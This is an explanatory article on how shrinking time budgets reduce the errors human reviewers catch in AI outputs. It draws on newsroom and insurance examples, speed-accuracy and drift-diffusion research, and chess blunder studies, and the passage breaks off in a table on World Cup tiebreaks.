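# How time pressure degrades human review of AI outputs, with evidence from speed chess

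## Why does review time matter, and what can chess say about it?

Human review of AI output means a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. Newspapers, insurers and software companies all use some form of it, usually because someone has to be accountable for the result. The time a reviewer has for each item, called the time budget, can range from several minutes down to about a second. The practical question is how many mistakes get through as the time budget shrinks.

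At Bergens Tidende, a regional daily in Norway, an AI model writes a short version of each finished story, which the reporter checks before an editor does. *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) cites an editor's estimate that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes. Writing the short version by hand would take three to five minutes. VG, the country's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 articles a day, and an AI model proposes a headline, search terms and similar details for each one. A second model screens the suggestions, then each story's own journalist checks what is left, and in some newsrooms an editor checks it too.

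People inside the newsrooms guessed these times without measuring them, and the owner of both papers helps to fund Trattner's research centre. Still, the explanation for the short check is plausible. The reporter has just written the story and already knows what a correct summary would contain. An office worker who receives an AI-written report on an unfamiliar subject has to find that out first, and so can check much less in a minute.

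The American health insurer Cigna ran a far faster review, which ProPublica described in 2023 from internal records and interviews with former staff. Software checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for that diagnosis, and flagged mismatches. This rule matching is much simpler than generative AI, but the human step is similar, since a doctor signs off on what a machine proposes. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor described signing off fifty denials in ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

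Appeals don't show how many of those denials were wrong. One looks wrong, because an outside reviewer found a patient's $350 vitamin D test medically necessary seven months after the test. But Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so most mistakes would have gone unchallenged. A congressional inquiry, which ProPublica also covered, cited a reversal rate of about 80% for appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans. That figure cannot be used as an error rate, because those denials were refusals to authorise treatment in advance, a different kind of decision, and patients appealed only about one in five of them.

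In software, reviewers are pressed for time because there is more code to review. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that over a year at Meta the number of lines per code change rose by 106% and the number of changes per developer by 51%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now gives colleagues about three times as much code to read. Some of the extra code delays reviews instead of rushing them, since Meta's reviewers now get to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, covers a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, which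 is a reason to treat the numbers with some caution. MIT Sloan notes that when reviewers can't keep up, the code often ships anyway.

### Checking has no natural end

A tight time budget is more worrying because reviewers cannot tell when they have finished. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, explains why they cannot in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an essay that also ran on the Kansas Press Association's site. A writer generally knows when a draft is good enough, but a reviewer does not know whether the item contains an error, where it might be or what form it might take.

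A reviewer who has read a summary for thirty seconds and found no errors can't tell whether the summary is correct or they just haven't reached the error yet. With more time, they could check another figure or look up a name. The search usually ends because of something outside the task, such as a deadline or a long queue. Cutting the time budget therefore makes people stop earlier in a search they would have left unfinished anyway.

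Feigh adds two reasons why reviewers might stop early. They have to correct any error they find and then check again, and a search that finds nothing feels like no progress. When a system is usually right, people may also gradually become less vigilant. AI output gives few clues about where to look, since good and bad work have the same confident tone.

Reviewers who stop early are more likely to miss some mistakes than others. They can spot a misspelt headline at once, but a subtle error, such as a wrong year in a summary, looks right at a glance, and finding it takes a lookup, a calculation or several steps of reasoning.

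### Counting what a reviewer catches

Imagine 100 AI-written summaries, 10 of them wrong, and a reviewer who accepts or rejects each one. The numbers below are invented.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Correct summaries | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, here 7 of 10, or 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly rejects, here 9 of 90, or 10%. The three wrong summaries that the reviewer accepted are escaped errors, meaning errors that remain after review. They make up 3 of the 84 accepted items, or about 3.6%, compared with an error rate of 10% in the original batch.

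Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer. A reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100% but is useless. Approving all 100 without reading them catches no errors, yet it produces 90 correct decisions, more than the 88 made by the reviewer in the table. Overall accuracy can therefore be high even when review catches nothing, and it rises as errors become rarer.

Filling in such a table requires someone who knows which items were wrong, and workplaces rarely have that person. Trattner says that, as far as Bergens Tidende knows, it has never published a critical mistake through its AI summaries, but an error that reviewers missed may also have gone unnoticed after publication. This is the main reason to look at chess, where researchers can establish afterwards, for millions of decisions, whether a person under time pressure made a mistake.

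### The chess a non-player needs

In a timed game, each player has a clock that runs only during that player's turns. A player whose clock reaches zero usually loses. The most common rules don't fix the time for each move, so players divide their time as they see fit. The time spent on a move therefore differs from the remaining clock, which is the time a player has left for the rest of the game. Many games also have an increment, a few seconds added to a player's clock with each move.

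Lichess, a free chess site run by a charity, classifies games by speed, using the starting time plus 40 times the increment, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A game with five minutes per player and a three-second increment counts as 300 + 120 = 420 seconds, which makes it blitz. Dividing the boundaries between classes by 40 moves gives a rough time per move.

| Class | Estimated time per player | Average per move over 40 moves |
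|---|---|---|
| Bullet | under 3 minutes | under 4.5 seconds |
| Blitz | 3 to under 8 minutes | 4.5 to 12 seconds |
| Rapid | 8 to under 25 minutes | 12 to 37.5 seconds |
| Classical | 25 minutes or more | 37.5 seconds or more |

Other organisers set different cutoffs between time controls, and classical games in serious tournaments last for hours. A player who spent 1.2 seconds on each move, as Cigna did on each claim, would use 48 seconds in a 40-move game.

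An Elo rating expresses playing strength as a number, which the system computes from a player's results. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, put most amateurs between 1000 and 2000 and the world's elite above 2500 or 2600. Only the difference between two ratings carries meaning. If a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, a player who is rated D points above the opponent can expect a score of

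1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score 0.91 points per game, and a player rated 200 points above is expected to score 0.76. Lichess uses a newer method, Glicko-2, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Lichess warns against comparing ratings across sites, so an 1800 player in one study may be weaker or stronger than an 1800 player in a study that uses another site's ratings.

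A chess engine is a program, stronger than any human, that scores positions and moves in centipawns, or hundredths of the value of a pawn. Centipawn loss is how far a move falls short of the engine's best move, so the best move loses zero. Lichess includes a sample game with its public database that shows what the records look like. Both players started with about 30 seconds. Before White's thirteenth move, the engine scored the game as almost level, at −0.12 pawns from White's side. White spent nine seconds on the move, leaving two on the clock, and the score fell to −4.14, a loss of about 400 centipawns. White then ran out of time. The thirteenth move was both White's longest think and White's worst move of the game. Players stop to think where the position is hard, so records like this don't show that thinking longer makes moves worse.

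A serious error of this kind is a blunder, but the threshold differs from study to study. A fixed number of centipawns makes a poor threshold because the same loss can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Lichess therefore converts engine scores into winning chances, using a curve that it fitted to real games:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1).

Under this formula, a player who drops 300 centipawns from a level position goes from a 50% chance of winning to about 25%. A player who is already 900 centipawns ahead and drops the same 300 goes from about 96% to 90%. Even after that correction, the score describes only how sound a move was, not how hard a better one was to find. Any comparison between fast and slow decisions has to account for that difficulty as well.

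Engines also make mistakes. An engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result, and then it is hard to call the second one a mistake. Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem by using tablebases, which are complete solutions of positions with few pieces. Programmers build a tablebase by working backwards from checkmate until they know whether each position is a win, draw or loss with perfect play by both sides. This let the researchers define a blunder exactly, as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They left out positions that were already lost, because no move could make the result worse.

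This certainty is limited to positions with few pieces. Anderson and colleagues used positions with at most six, counting kings and pawns, so they covered only the last phase of a game. Tablebases have since grown to cover all seven-piece positions. Lichess' *Op1* describes adding some of the eight-piece positions, which take up 63 tebibytes, and reports no prospect yet of the full set. Positions with few pieces can still be hard. Amateurs often make mistakes in six-piece endings, and the best players in the world sometimes do too.

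Chess records combine several things that researchers who study error want but rarely find together. The decisions are difficult even for experts, a computer can grade them afterwards, and the records show who made each decision and how much time they had. The datasets are also large. Anderson and colleagues drew 24.6 million decisions from an online server for amateurs and another 880,000 from international tournaments. The Lichess database held 7.95 billion rated games by June 2026, with clock times since April 2017. About 6% of the games, or several hundred million, include engine scores, though the scored games may not be typical of the rest.

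Reviewing differs from choosing a chess move, however, because a player has to produce an answer, while a reviewer receives a finished one and can let it through by doing nothing. A blunder rate is the share of a player's own decisions that go wrong, so it can't be converted directly into the share of someone else's errors that a reviewer would catch.

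## How does accuracy depend on time in laboratory experiments?

In 1911 Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length, asked which was longer, and found that accuracy changed in an orderly way with the time they took. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, reviews the century of research that followed and describes the same trade-off in ants, bumblebees, monkeys and people. The tasks are far simpler than reviewing a report, but the experimenter can control the time. Chess players think longer about hard positions, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of time from the effect of difficulty. An experimenter can set the same time limit for easy and hard items, so a drop in accuracy under a shorter limit comes from the limit itself.

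### The speed-accuracy curve

Researchers can control how long people have to decide by making them answer on cue. An item appears on a screen, a tone sounds after an unpredictable delay, and the person has to answer at once. Researchers repeat this with many delays and plot accuracy against the time allowed, which gives a speed-accuracy curve. At very short delays, people do no better than chance. Past a certain minimum time, their accuracy climbs steeply and then levels off.

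The psychologist Wayne Wickelgren set out the standard equation for this shape in 1977:

d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ))) for t above δ, and d′(t) = 0 before that.

t is the time from the item's appearance to the answer, and d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures accuracy and is explained below. The minimum time is δ, the accuracy ceiling is λ, and β sets how fast accuracy rises toward the ceiling after δ. At time δ + 1/β, accuracy is about 63% of the ceiling.

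Suppose the minimum time is 0.3 seconds, β is 2 per second and the ceiling is 2. These values are invented. The last column assumes that half the items are right and half wrong, and that the person doesn't favour either answer.

| Time allowed | d′ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 0 | 50% |
| 0.8 seconds | 1.26 | 74% |
| 1.3 seconds | 1.73 | 81% |
| 1.8 seconds | 1.90 | 83% |
| No limit | 2.00 | 84% |

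Cutting the time from 1.8 to 1.3 seconds lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Cutting it to 0.8 seconds lowers accuracy by another 7 points, and cutting it to 0.3 seconds lowers it by another 24, which leaves the person guessing. The effect of a cut therefore depends heavily on how much time the person had to begin with.

Accuracy can rise steeply with viewing time. In *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* (Salinas, Scerra and colleagues, 2014), two monkeys had to look at whichever of two dots matched a given colour, and had to start preparing the eye movement before the colours appeared. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 87.5% with only 24 more milliseconds of viewing time in one monkey and 40 in the other.

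A full curve of accuracy against time can also distinguish people who are slow from people who can't do the task. In an experiment by Heitz and Engle, participants had to name the middle letter in a row such as HHSHH, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. People with low and high working memory capacity both began near chance and reached about the same ceiling, but accuracy rose more slowly in the low-capacity group. With a single short deadline, that group would have looked worse at the task rather than slower.

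Language researchers use the same equation for judgements a little closer to checking text. *The structure-sensitivity of memory access*, for example, uses it to describe how quickly people can tell acceptable Mandarin sentences from unacceptable ones.

### Telling right from wrong, and leaning towards yes

A percentage of correct answers mixes a person's ability to tell right from wrong with the answer they lean towards when unsure. The measure d′ isolates the ability, which researchers call discrimination. For a reviewer,

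d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% gives 0, and 84% gives about 1.

The reviewer in the invented table of 100 summaries caught 70% of the errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct summaries, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 (0.52 + 1.28). A colleague who rejects anything doubtful might catch 90% of the errors but wrongly reject 30% of the correct summaries, or 27 of 90. The colleague's d′ would also be about 1.8.

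The two reviewers differ only in response bias, meaning how readily they reject. If time pressure made the second reviewer behave like the first, the detection rate would fall from 90% to 70% with no loss of discrimination (d′), and a manager could in principle reverse the change by asking the reviewer to reject more readily. A fall in d′ is harder to fix, because a reviewer whose d′ is zero rejects wrong and correct items equally often, and rejecting more readily only sends back more of both.

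### How evidence builds up to an answer

The curve shows how accuracy changes with time, but not why. The most widely used explanation comes from a problem much like review. Abraham Wald and Alan Turing independently worked out how to reach a decision from as few samples as possible. In Heitz's example, an inspector must decide whether a batch of products has too many defects to accept. The inspector examines one unit at a time and stops once the evidence for either answer is strong enough. By 1960 psychologists had turned this procedure into a model of how people make quick choices.

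The modern version is the drift-diffusion model, described in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?* (Bogacz, Hu and colleagues, 2010). A person facing two possible answers keeps a running total of the evidence, starting at zero, which favours neither. The total drifts towards the correct answer at an average rate v, while noise of size s pushes it up and down. The person gives the correct answer when the total reaches a boundary at +a, or the wrong one if noise carries it to −a first. Seeing the item and pressing a button take some further time.

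Two formulas follow from this:

Chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va/s²))

Mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. In the table, the noise level is 1 and time is in seconds.

| Strength of evidence (v) | Boundary (a) | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 38% | 0.98 |
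| 0.25 | 0.5 | 44% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 12% | 12.2 |

With strong evidence, halving the boundary cuts decision time by about 70% and more than doubles the errors. Weak evidence, with v at 0.25, is the laboratory equivalent of a subtle error in an AI output. If the boundary stays at 1, people take only slightly longer to judge the weak item than the strong one, and they get it wrong 38% of the time. Reducing that to 12%, the error rate for strong evidence, requires a boundary of 4 and takes 16 times as long as the strong item did, because the time needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/v².

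People don't seem to give hard items nearly that much extra time. In *The Diffusion Decision Model*, Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) asked 15 students to judge whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. They varied the difficulty by changing the share of dots that moved together, from half to one in twenty. Accuracy fell from 94% to 58% as the task got harder, but the average response time rose only from about 550 to 660 milliseconds. The students were told to be both fast and accurate, and easy and hard trials were mixed together. A reviewer's queue also mixes easy and hard items, and nothing marks a subtle error as needing 16 times the usual attention.

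The model also explains why slow answers are often the worse ones. In an illustration by Ratcliff and McKoon, people answer easy items in 400 milliseconds on average and get 5% wrong, while they answer harder items in 600 milliseconds and get 20% wrong. If the two kinds are equally common, wrong answers take about 560 milliseconds on average and correct ones about 490. Raising the boundary would still make answers to both kinds more accurate. The time a person takes therefore has to be distinguished from the time they are allowed, and chess records mostly show the time taken.

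How high people set the boundary depends partly on what they gain from it. Suppose a person earns a point for each correct answer and every item carries one second of overhead. With strong evidence, a boundary of 1 earns 0.50 points per second and a boundary of 0.5 earns 0.59, so the less accurate policy earns more. With weak evidence, they earn 0.31 and 0.45, while guessing immediately earns 0.50. Bogacz and colleagues make the general point that when a task is hard enough, guessing without gathering any evidence earns the most per unit of time. Their volunteers were on average slower and more accurate than the highest-earning policy requires, though the 30–50% who earned the most followed it.

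### What changes under time pressure

Time pressure can lower accuracy in several ways, not all of which show up in d′. A person may run out of time, so that an answer is due before the evidence has reached either boundary, as happens with an unpredictable tone. A person who knows about a deadline in advance can instead lower their standard for answering, which in the model means moving both boundaries inward before the item appears. Either way, answers rest on less evidence and d′ falls. But running out of time affects only the slow items, while a lower standard affects every item, including those the person had time to finish.

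In practice, deadlines and cues can produce similar results. Heitz describes a study by Dambacher and Hübner that tested the same people on the same task with both methods. The curves agreed closely, though accuracy was somewhat lower with cues. An instruction to hurry can also change more than the boundary. *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* (Arnold, Bröder and Bayen, 2015) reports a memory experiment in which it also changed the estimated rate at which people gathered evidence about items they had not seen before.

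Some hurried people may also stop checking certain items. Early "fast guess" models explained the whole trade-off between speed and accuracy as a mixture of careful answers and random guesses, and results from a simple colour task fitted them well. But when Swensson gave people a harder comparison and set aside the likely guesses, accuracy still varied with time. So guessing explains at most part of the trade-off, though a doctor who signs off fifty denials in ten seconds is probably doing something closer to fast guessing than to deciding with a lowered boundary.

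The remaining possibility is a shift towards accepting or rejecting. In the drift-diffusion model, a person who leans towards accepting starts the running total closer to that boundary. Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give the error rate for any starting point. If a reviewer starts a distance x towards "accept", the chance of accepting a wrong item is

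(e^(2vx/s²) − e^(−2va/s²)) / (e^(2va/s²) − e^(−2va/s²)).

With v = s = 1 again, a reviewer with no lean catches 88% of errors when the boundary is at 1 and 73% when it is at 0.5. A reviewer who starts 0.25 towards accepting catches 79% and 46%. The lean is the same size in both cases, but it covers a quarter of the distance to "accept" when the boundary is at 1 and half when it is at 0.5. A reviewer who already trusts the source can therefore miss many more errors when hurried, even if that trust hasn't changed.

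### Judging news in six seconds

*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that distinguishes a loss of discrimination from a shift in bias. The analysis covered 760 Americans recruited online, who each judged whether 32 news headlines were accurate. The headlines were laid out as Facebook posts, and half were true and half false. One group had no time limit. The other had six seconds per headline and lost a five-pence bonus for answering late.

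| | No limit | Six seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.7% | 69.6% |
| Discrimination | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| Response bias (negative means leaning towards "false") | −0.39 | −0.34 |

Discrimination between true and false headlines fell by almost a fifth under the time limit. The small difference in bias could have been due to chance. Participants tended to call headlines false with or without the limit, but they were less accurate on both true and false headlines when they had less time. A reviewer with the same pattern would miss more errors and reject more correct items.

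The loss of three percentage points offers little reassurance because the six-second limit was mild. In a pilot without a limit, the median answer took 6.9 seconds. With only two time conditions, the experiment also can't show at what time limits accuracy falls fastest. Familiarity affected bias much more than the time limit did. People were far more likely to call a headline true if they thought they had seen it before, and they were also worse at telling true from false among such headlines.

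The finding that bias stays the same may not hold in other experiments. Sultan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bago, Rand and Pennycook in which people first judged headlines within seven seconds while doing a second mental task, then revised their answers with no time limit. The revised answers were more accurate, mainly because people believed fewer false headlines, while their belief in true ones changed little.

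Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, found a similar imbalance outside the laboratory. For two weeks, 110 participants, mostly female students at a German university, received three fresh news items a day on their phones. Some items were original, some were paraphrases by GPT-4, and some were versions into which GPT-4 had inserted false information. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely each item was to be accurate. In half the conditions, the text disappeared after seven seconds, but participants had unlimited time to answer.

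False items were rated 1.09 points lower than true ones without the seven-second limit, and about 0.82 points lower with it. Ratings of true items barely changed, while false items became more believable. This is consistent with people becoming worse at telling true items from false ones and slightly more inclined to believe both. But the time limit may not explain the whole difference, because people without it could still see the text while they answered, while those with seven seconds had to rely on memory.

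The proportion of items that are wrong could also matter. Half the headlines in Sultan and colleagues' experiment were false, which gives people good reason to be suspicious. A reviewer who finds one error in every fifty items has much less reason to be, and may start out inclined to accept each item.

### Judgements that take longer than a second

Most of the evidence for the drift-diffusion model comes from judgements that last about a second. Ratcliff and McKoon advise using it only where the average response takes less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds and the decision has a single stage, which excludes reasoning. Lerche, von Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Diffusion Modeling and Intelligence*, later applied the model to 18 tasks, the more complex of which took about three seconds. In *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure*, a curve much like Wickelgren's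 describes judgements about dots with time windows from 0.7 to 4.2 seconds. Checking an AI-written report can take minutes, far longer than the tasks in these studies.

The number of stages in a review is probably a bigger problem than its length. In the laboratory, evidence about a single question accumulates at a steady average rate from the moment the item appears. A reviewer reads dozens of claims and has to decide which ones to check. If a summary gives the wrong year, the reviewer has no evidence of the error until they look up the right one. For that error, the minimum time δ could be half a minute instead of a third of a second, and a reviewer who never looks up the year stays at chance however long they reread the sentence.

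## How often do chess players err as the clock runs down?

The laboratory curves describe judgements that take a few seconds at most, but choosing a chess move, like finding a subtle error, often takes several steps of reasoning. Anderson and colleagues used games from the Free Internet Chess Server, a site for amateurs, in which each player had three minutes for the whole game. For every position with six pieces or fewer, they recorded the time left on the player's clock and used a tablebase to check whether the player's move gave away a win or a draw.

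Blunder rates barely changed as the remaining time fell from over a minute to about ten seconds, then rose steeply. With ten seconds left, players blundered on about 5% of moves if they were among the strongest and 7.5% if they were among the weakest. As the clock approached zero, the rate came close to 11% at every rating, so it more than doubled for the strongest players and rose by about half for the weakest.

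In nine of the most common positions, the median move took 0.735 seconds, so a player moving at that pace could make 13 moves in ten seconds. A player with a minute left may also spend no longer on a move than a player with fifteen seconds. The flat part of the curve therefore shows only that having more time left made little difference, and thinking longer might still have helped. Players blundered more on the moves they thought about longest, probably because those moves were hard, so the time spent on each move can't show whether longer thought helps.

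### Blunder potential

The position affected how often players blundered much more than the clock did. Anderson and colleagues measured how dangerous a position is by its blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 12 of 20 legal moves give away a win, the blunder potential is 0.6, and a player who moved at random would blunder 60% of the time.

Real players do far better than that. Their results roughly fit a model in which a player is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. If β is the blunder potential, then

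blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best fit was a c of about 15 for the online amateurs and about 100 for players in international tournaments. The formula gives these rates:

| Blunder potential | Online amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Each 0.2 increase in blunder potential at least doubles the amateurs' blunder rate, more than a large gain in time could offset. Among players rated 1500 to 1599, those with 8 to 12 seconds left blundered less often than those with over a minute left whose positions had a blunder potential 0.2 higher. Even a large advantage in both skill and time could fail to offset a higher blunder potential. Players rated 1200 with 5 to 8 seconds left, in positions with a blunder potential of 0.4, blundered less often than players rated 1800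 with 42 to 58 seconds left, in positions with a blunder potential of 0.8. A player rated 1800 would expect to score 0.97 points in a game against a player rated 1200.

Extra time reduced blunders by a larger proportion for stronger players. It helped proportionally less in positions with a high blunder potential. The drift-diffusion model predicts a similar result for these positions if they offer weaker evidence for the right move, because requiring more evidence before choosing a move then removes a smaller share of the errors.

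Anderson and colleagues also tested how well a computer could predict blunders from features of the position, the players' ratings or the time left on the clock. They used 600,000 decisions, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Position features gave 75% accuracy, ratings 55% and the clock 53%. Adding ratings and clock to the position features did not improve accuracy, although both had some predictive value when the researchers compared players in the same position.

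A factor can predict individual errors poorly and still have a large effect when it applies. Suppose players blunder on 12% of moves when nearly out of time and on 6% otherwise, and that they make one move in ten when nearly out of time. In a sample that is half blunders, predicting a blunder whenever time was short would be right only about 54% of the time, even though being short of time doubles the risk. The 53% figure therefore doesn't show that running out of time is harmless.

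People can partly tell which positions are dangerous. In an online quiz, Anderson and colleagues showed 720 participants pairs of positions, along with the players' ratings and clocks, and asked them to pick the one in which White had blundered. Participants were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the computer model.

A 2026 preprint, *Nonlinear amplification of human decision errors under time pressure and positional ambiguity*, gives the clock a larger role. It covers 39,922 positions from the online blitz games of seven elite players, using engine scores instead of tablebases. In its models, time pressure was the most important predictor of blunders, and short time combined with a large difference in engine scores raised the risk further. But at a difference of 300 centipawns, the combination added only about 5.1%. If that multiplies the risk expected from the two factors separately,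 a 10% chance of a blunder would become about 10.5%. This ranking of clock and position doesn't directly contradict the tablebase study's, because the two studies differ in their players, kinds of position and measures of difficulty.

### Whole games of blitz

Endings with six pieces or fewer are a narrow sample of chess. *Hunting for Context in 336 Million Blitz Moves* (2026) covers whole games, again with three minutes per player and no increment. Jordi_Agost, a player who blogs on Chess.com, wrote it to establish a baseline of normal play that could help detect cheats. In this analysis, a blunder is a move that loses at least 100 centipawns.

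| Rating | Blunder rate with ample time | Blunder rate in the last 10 seconds | Proportional rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2099 | 12.0% (over one minute left) | 22.7% | 89% |
| 800–899 | 21.4% (over two minutes left) | 32.4% | 51% |

At every rating, play worsened sharply below 30 seconds and again below 10. The decline began earlier than in the simple endings, perhaps because a full board takes longer to examine. Both groups' error rates rose by about 11 percentage points, so the stronger players again had the larger proportional rise. But the gap between the groups didn't close as it did in the endings, perhaps partly because this analysis combines all moves made with under ten seconds left. In the tablebase study, error rates at different ratings converged only when almost no time was left.

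The comparison between ratings is less certain because one group's baseline is moves made with over two minutes left and the other's is moves made with over one minute left. The two-minute baseline covers only the first minute of a three-minute game, when players often know the opening by heart. Players blundered on only 6.6% of their first ten moves, and the two-minute baseline probably contains a larger share of these easy moves. If both groups had the same baseline, the weaker players' proportional rise would probably be even smaller.

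With so many moves, chance hardly affects the percentages, but they do depend on how a blunder is defined. Players rated 2000 to 2099 blundered on 9.3% of moves in undecided positions and 19.6% when they had an advantage, but losing 100 centipawns matters much less to a player who is already far ahead. A player with six seconds left may sensibly choose a simple way to win that an engine scores a pawn lower. Players also tend to run low on time late in the game, when one side is more often ahead, so the fixed 100-centipawn threshold may exaggerate the effect of time.

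### Grandmasters in slow and fast games

In a 2003 study (abstract in Chabris's *Selected Publications*), the psychologists Chabris and Hearst compared hundreds of games that the same 23 grandmasters played at two speeds, both slower than amateurs' three-minute games. Players had about three minutes per move on average in the slow games and less than 30 seconds in the fast games, which came from six tournaments in Monaco. A move counted as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than a chess engine's choice.

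In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, an unpublished reply to the study, Gobet (2003) reports that the grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in fast ones. If both kinds of game lasted 49 moves per side, the average for the fast games, that would be about one blunder in every two slow games and two in every three fast ones. The grandmasters also played blindfold games, without sight of the position, at about the fast speed. They made 7.63 blunders per 1,000 moves in these, which was not reliably different from the rate in the fast games.

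Chabris and Hearst called the loss of quality "definite and substantial". Gobet points out that players had less than a sixth of the time and made only 36.5% more blunders, which raised the share of moves that were blunders by less than 0.2 percentage points. Both descriptions fit the figures, because blunders are so rare at this level that a 36.5% increase adds few of them.

The count may also miss part of the effect of time pressure. Gobet notes that an engine with a 1.5-pawn threshold picks up mainly gross tactical mistakes, while top players often lose through an accumulation of small errors. Chabris and Hearst's results held when they raised the threshold to 3, 6 and 9 pawns, but that doesn't show what happens to errors below 1.5 pawns. Gobet also argues that the study's statistical tests were inappropriate because they treated moves as independent, when one blunder may make another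 more likely and a few players may have made most of the blunders.

Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, reanalysed the Monaco games with a newer engine and the same threshold. They found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves in the fast games, up from 6.85 in the original analysis. In fast games from the 2002–2007 tournaments, the rate was only 5.84. They favour practice as the explanation, because organisers shortened slow games from 2000 onwards and grandmasters had to learn to decide faster. The later players also had higher ratings, though Jeremic and colleagues attribute much of that to a general rise in ratings. The comparison doesn't separate practice from skill well enough to confirm their explanation. If it is right, people who regularly work under a short limit may lose less accuracy than people who have just had their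 time cut.

### Recognition or calculation?

The argument over the 36.5% figure reflects a dispute about how experts choose moves. Strong players recognise familiar patterns, which suggest good moves almost at once, but they also calculate, working through possible moves and replies. Cutting their time should hurt their play only a little if they rely mainly on recognition, but a lot if they rely mainly on calculation.

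Gobet's case for recognition starts with the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's observation that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. In 1988, Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared moves from speed chess and normal chess, and the loss of quality seemed small. But two grandmasters had rated the moves subjectively, and Chabris and Hearst objected that these ratings didn't even distinguish masters from class B players, who are ordinary club players, in normal games. Ratings that miss such a large difference in skill could easily miss the effect of time as well.

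Gobet and Herbert Simon studied matches in which the world champion Garry Kasparov played several strong opponents at once in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996). Kasparov had little time for each board, yet performed only slightly below his usual level. Chabris and Hearst criticised the lack of information about how much his results varied. Gobet's reply supplies it and adds some matches. The median performance was equivalent to a rating of 2682, and the middle half of the results spanned about 200 points, which is a wide spread for a claim about a slight decline.

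Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, asked whether players who are good at normal chess are also good at blitz. Blitz allowed five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Results in blitz tournaments accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings, a correlation of 0.9. Burns concluded that fast processes such as recognition explain much of the difference in skill, though search undoubtedly matters too. Differences between players also narrowed in blitz, but less among stronger players.

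A high correlation shows that players' ranking hardly changes, but not how much worse they all become. If every player's blunder rate doubled, the ranking would stay the same. The inference that strong players rely on recognition also assumes that blitz leaves almost no time for calculation. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) challenges that assumption and links expertise to more accurate calculation. If the best players calculate better even in blitz, they would keep their lead without relying on recognition alone.

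Gobet's main argument about the grandmasters has a similar gap. He reasons that if calculation were decisive and the number of positions a player examines were proportional to thinking time, cutting that time to a sixth should have increased blunders by far more than 36.5%. But each further step a player looks ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine. If the player considers three moves at every step, each further step triples that number, so six times as much time allows fewer than two extra steps. A modest rise in blunders is therefore compatible with calculation being important.

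Both sides of the dispute agree that recognition and calculation matter. Chabris and Hearst conclude that arguing over which dominates is "perhaps fruitless". Gobet gives recognition the larger role, since it guides players at each step of a calculation towards a few moves worth examining. He thinks experiments and computer models can establish how much each contributes. The error counts alone can't establish this, because neither theory predicts precisely how many extra blunders a given cut in time should produce.

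### World Cup tiebreaks

*Time Pressure and Strategic Risk-Taking in Professional Chess* (Carow and Witzig, 2024) studies the World Cups from 2013 to 2023, which are knockout tournaments. Players who are tied after two slow games play two faster ones, then even faster ones if still tied. The analysis covers each player's first 40 moves, except forced and obvious ones. The paper is mainly about risk, but it also reports how good the moves were. The time per move below is the starting time plus increments, averaged over 40 moves.

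| Format | Time per move | Best move played | Average centipawn loss |
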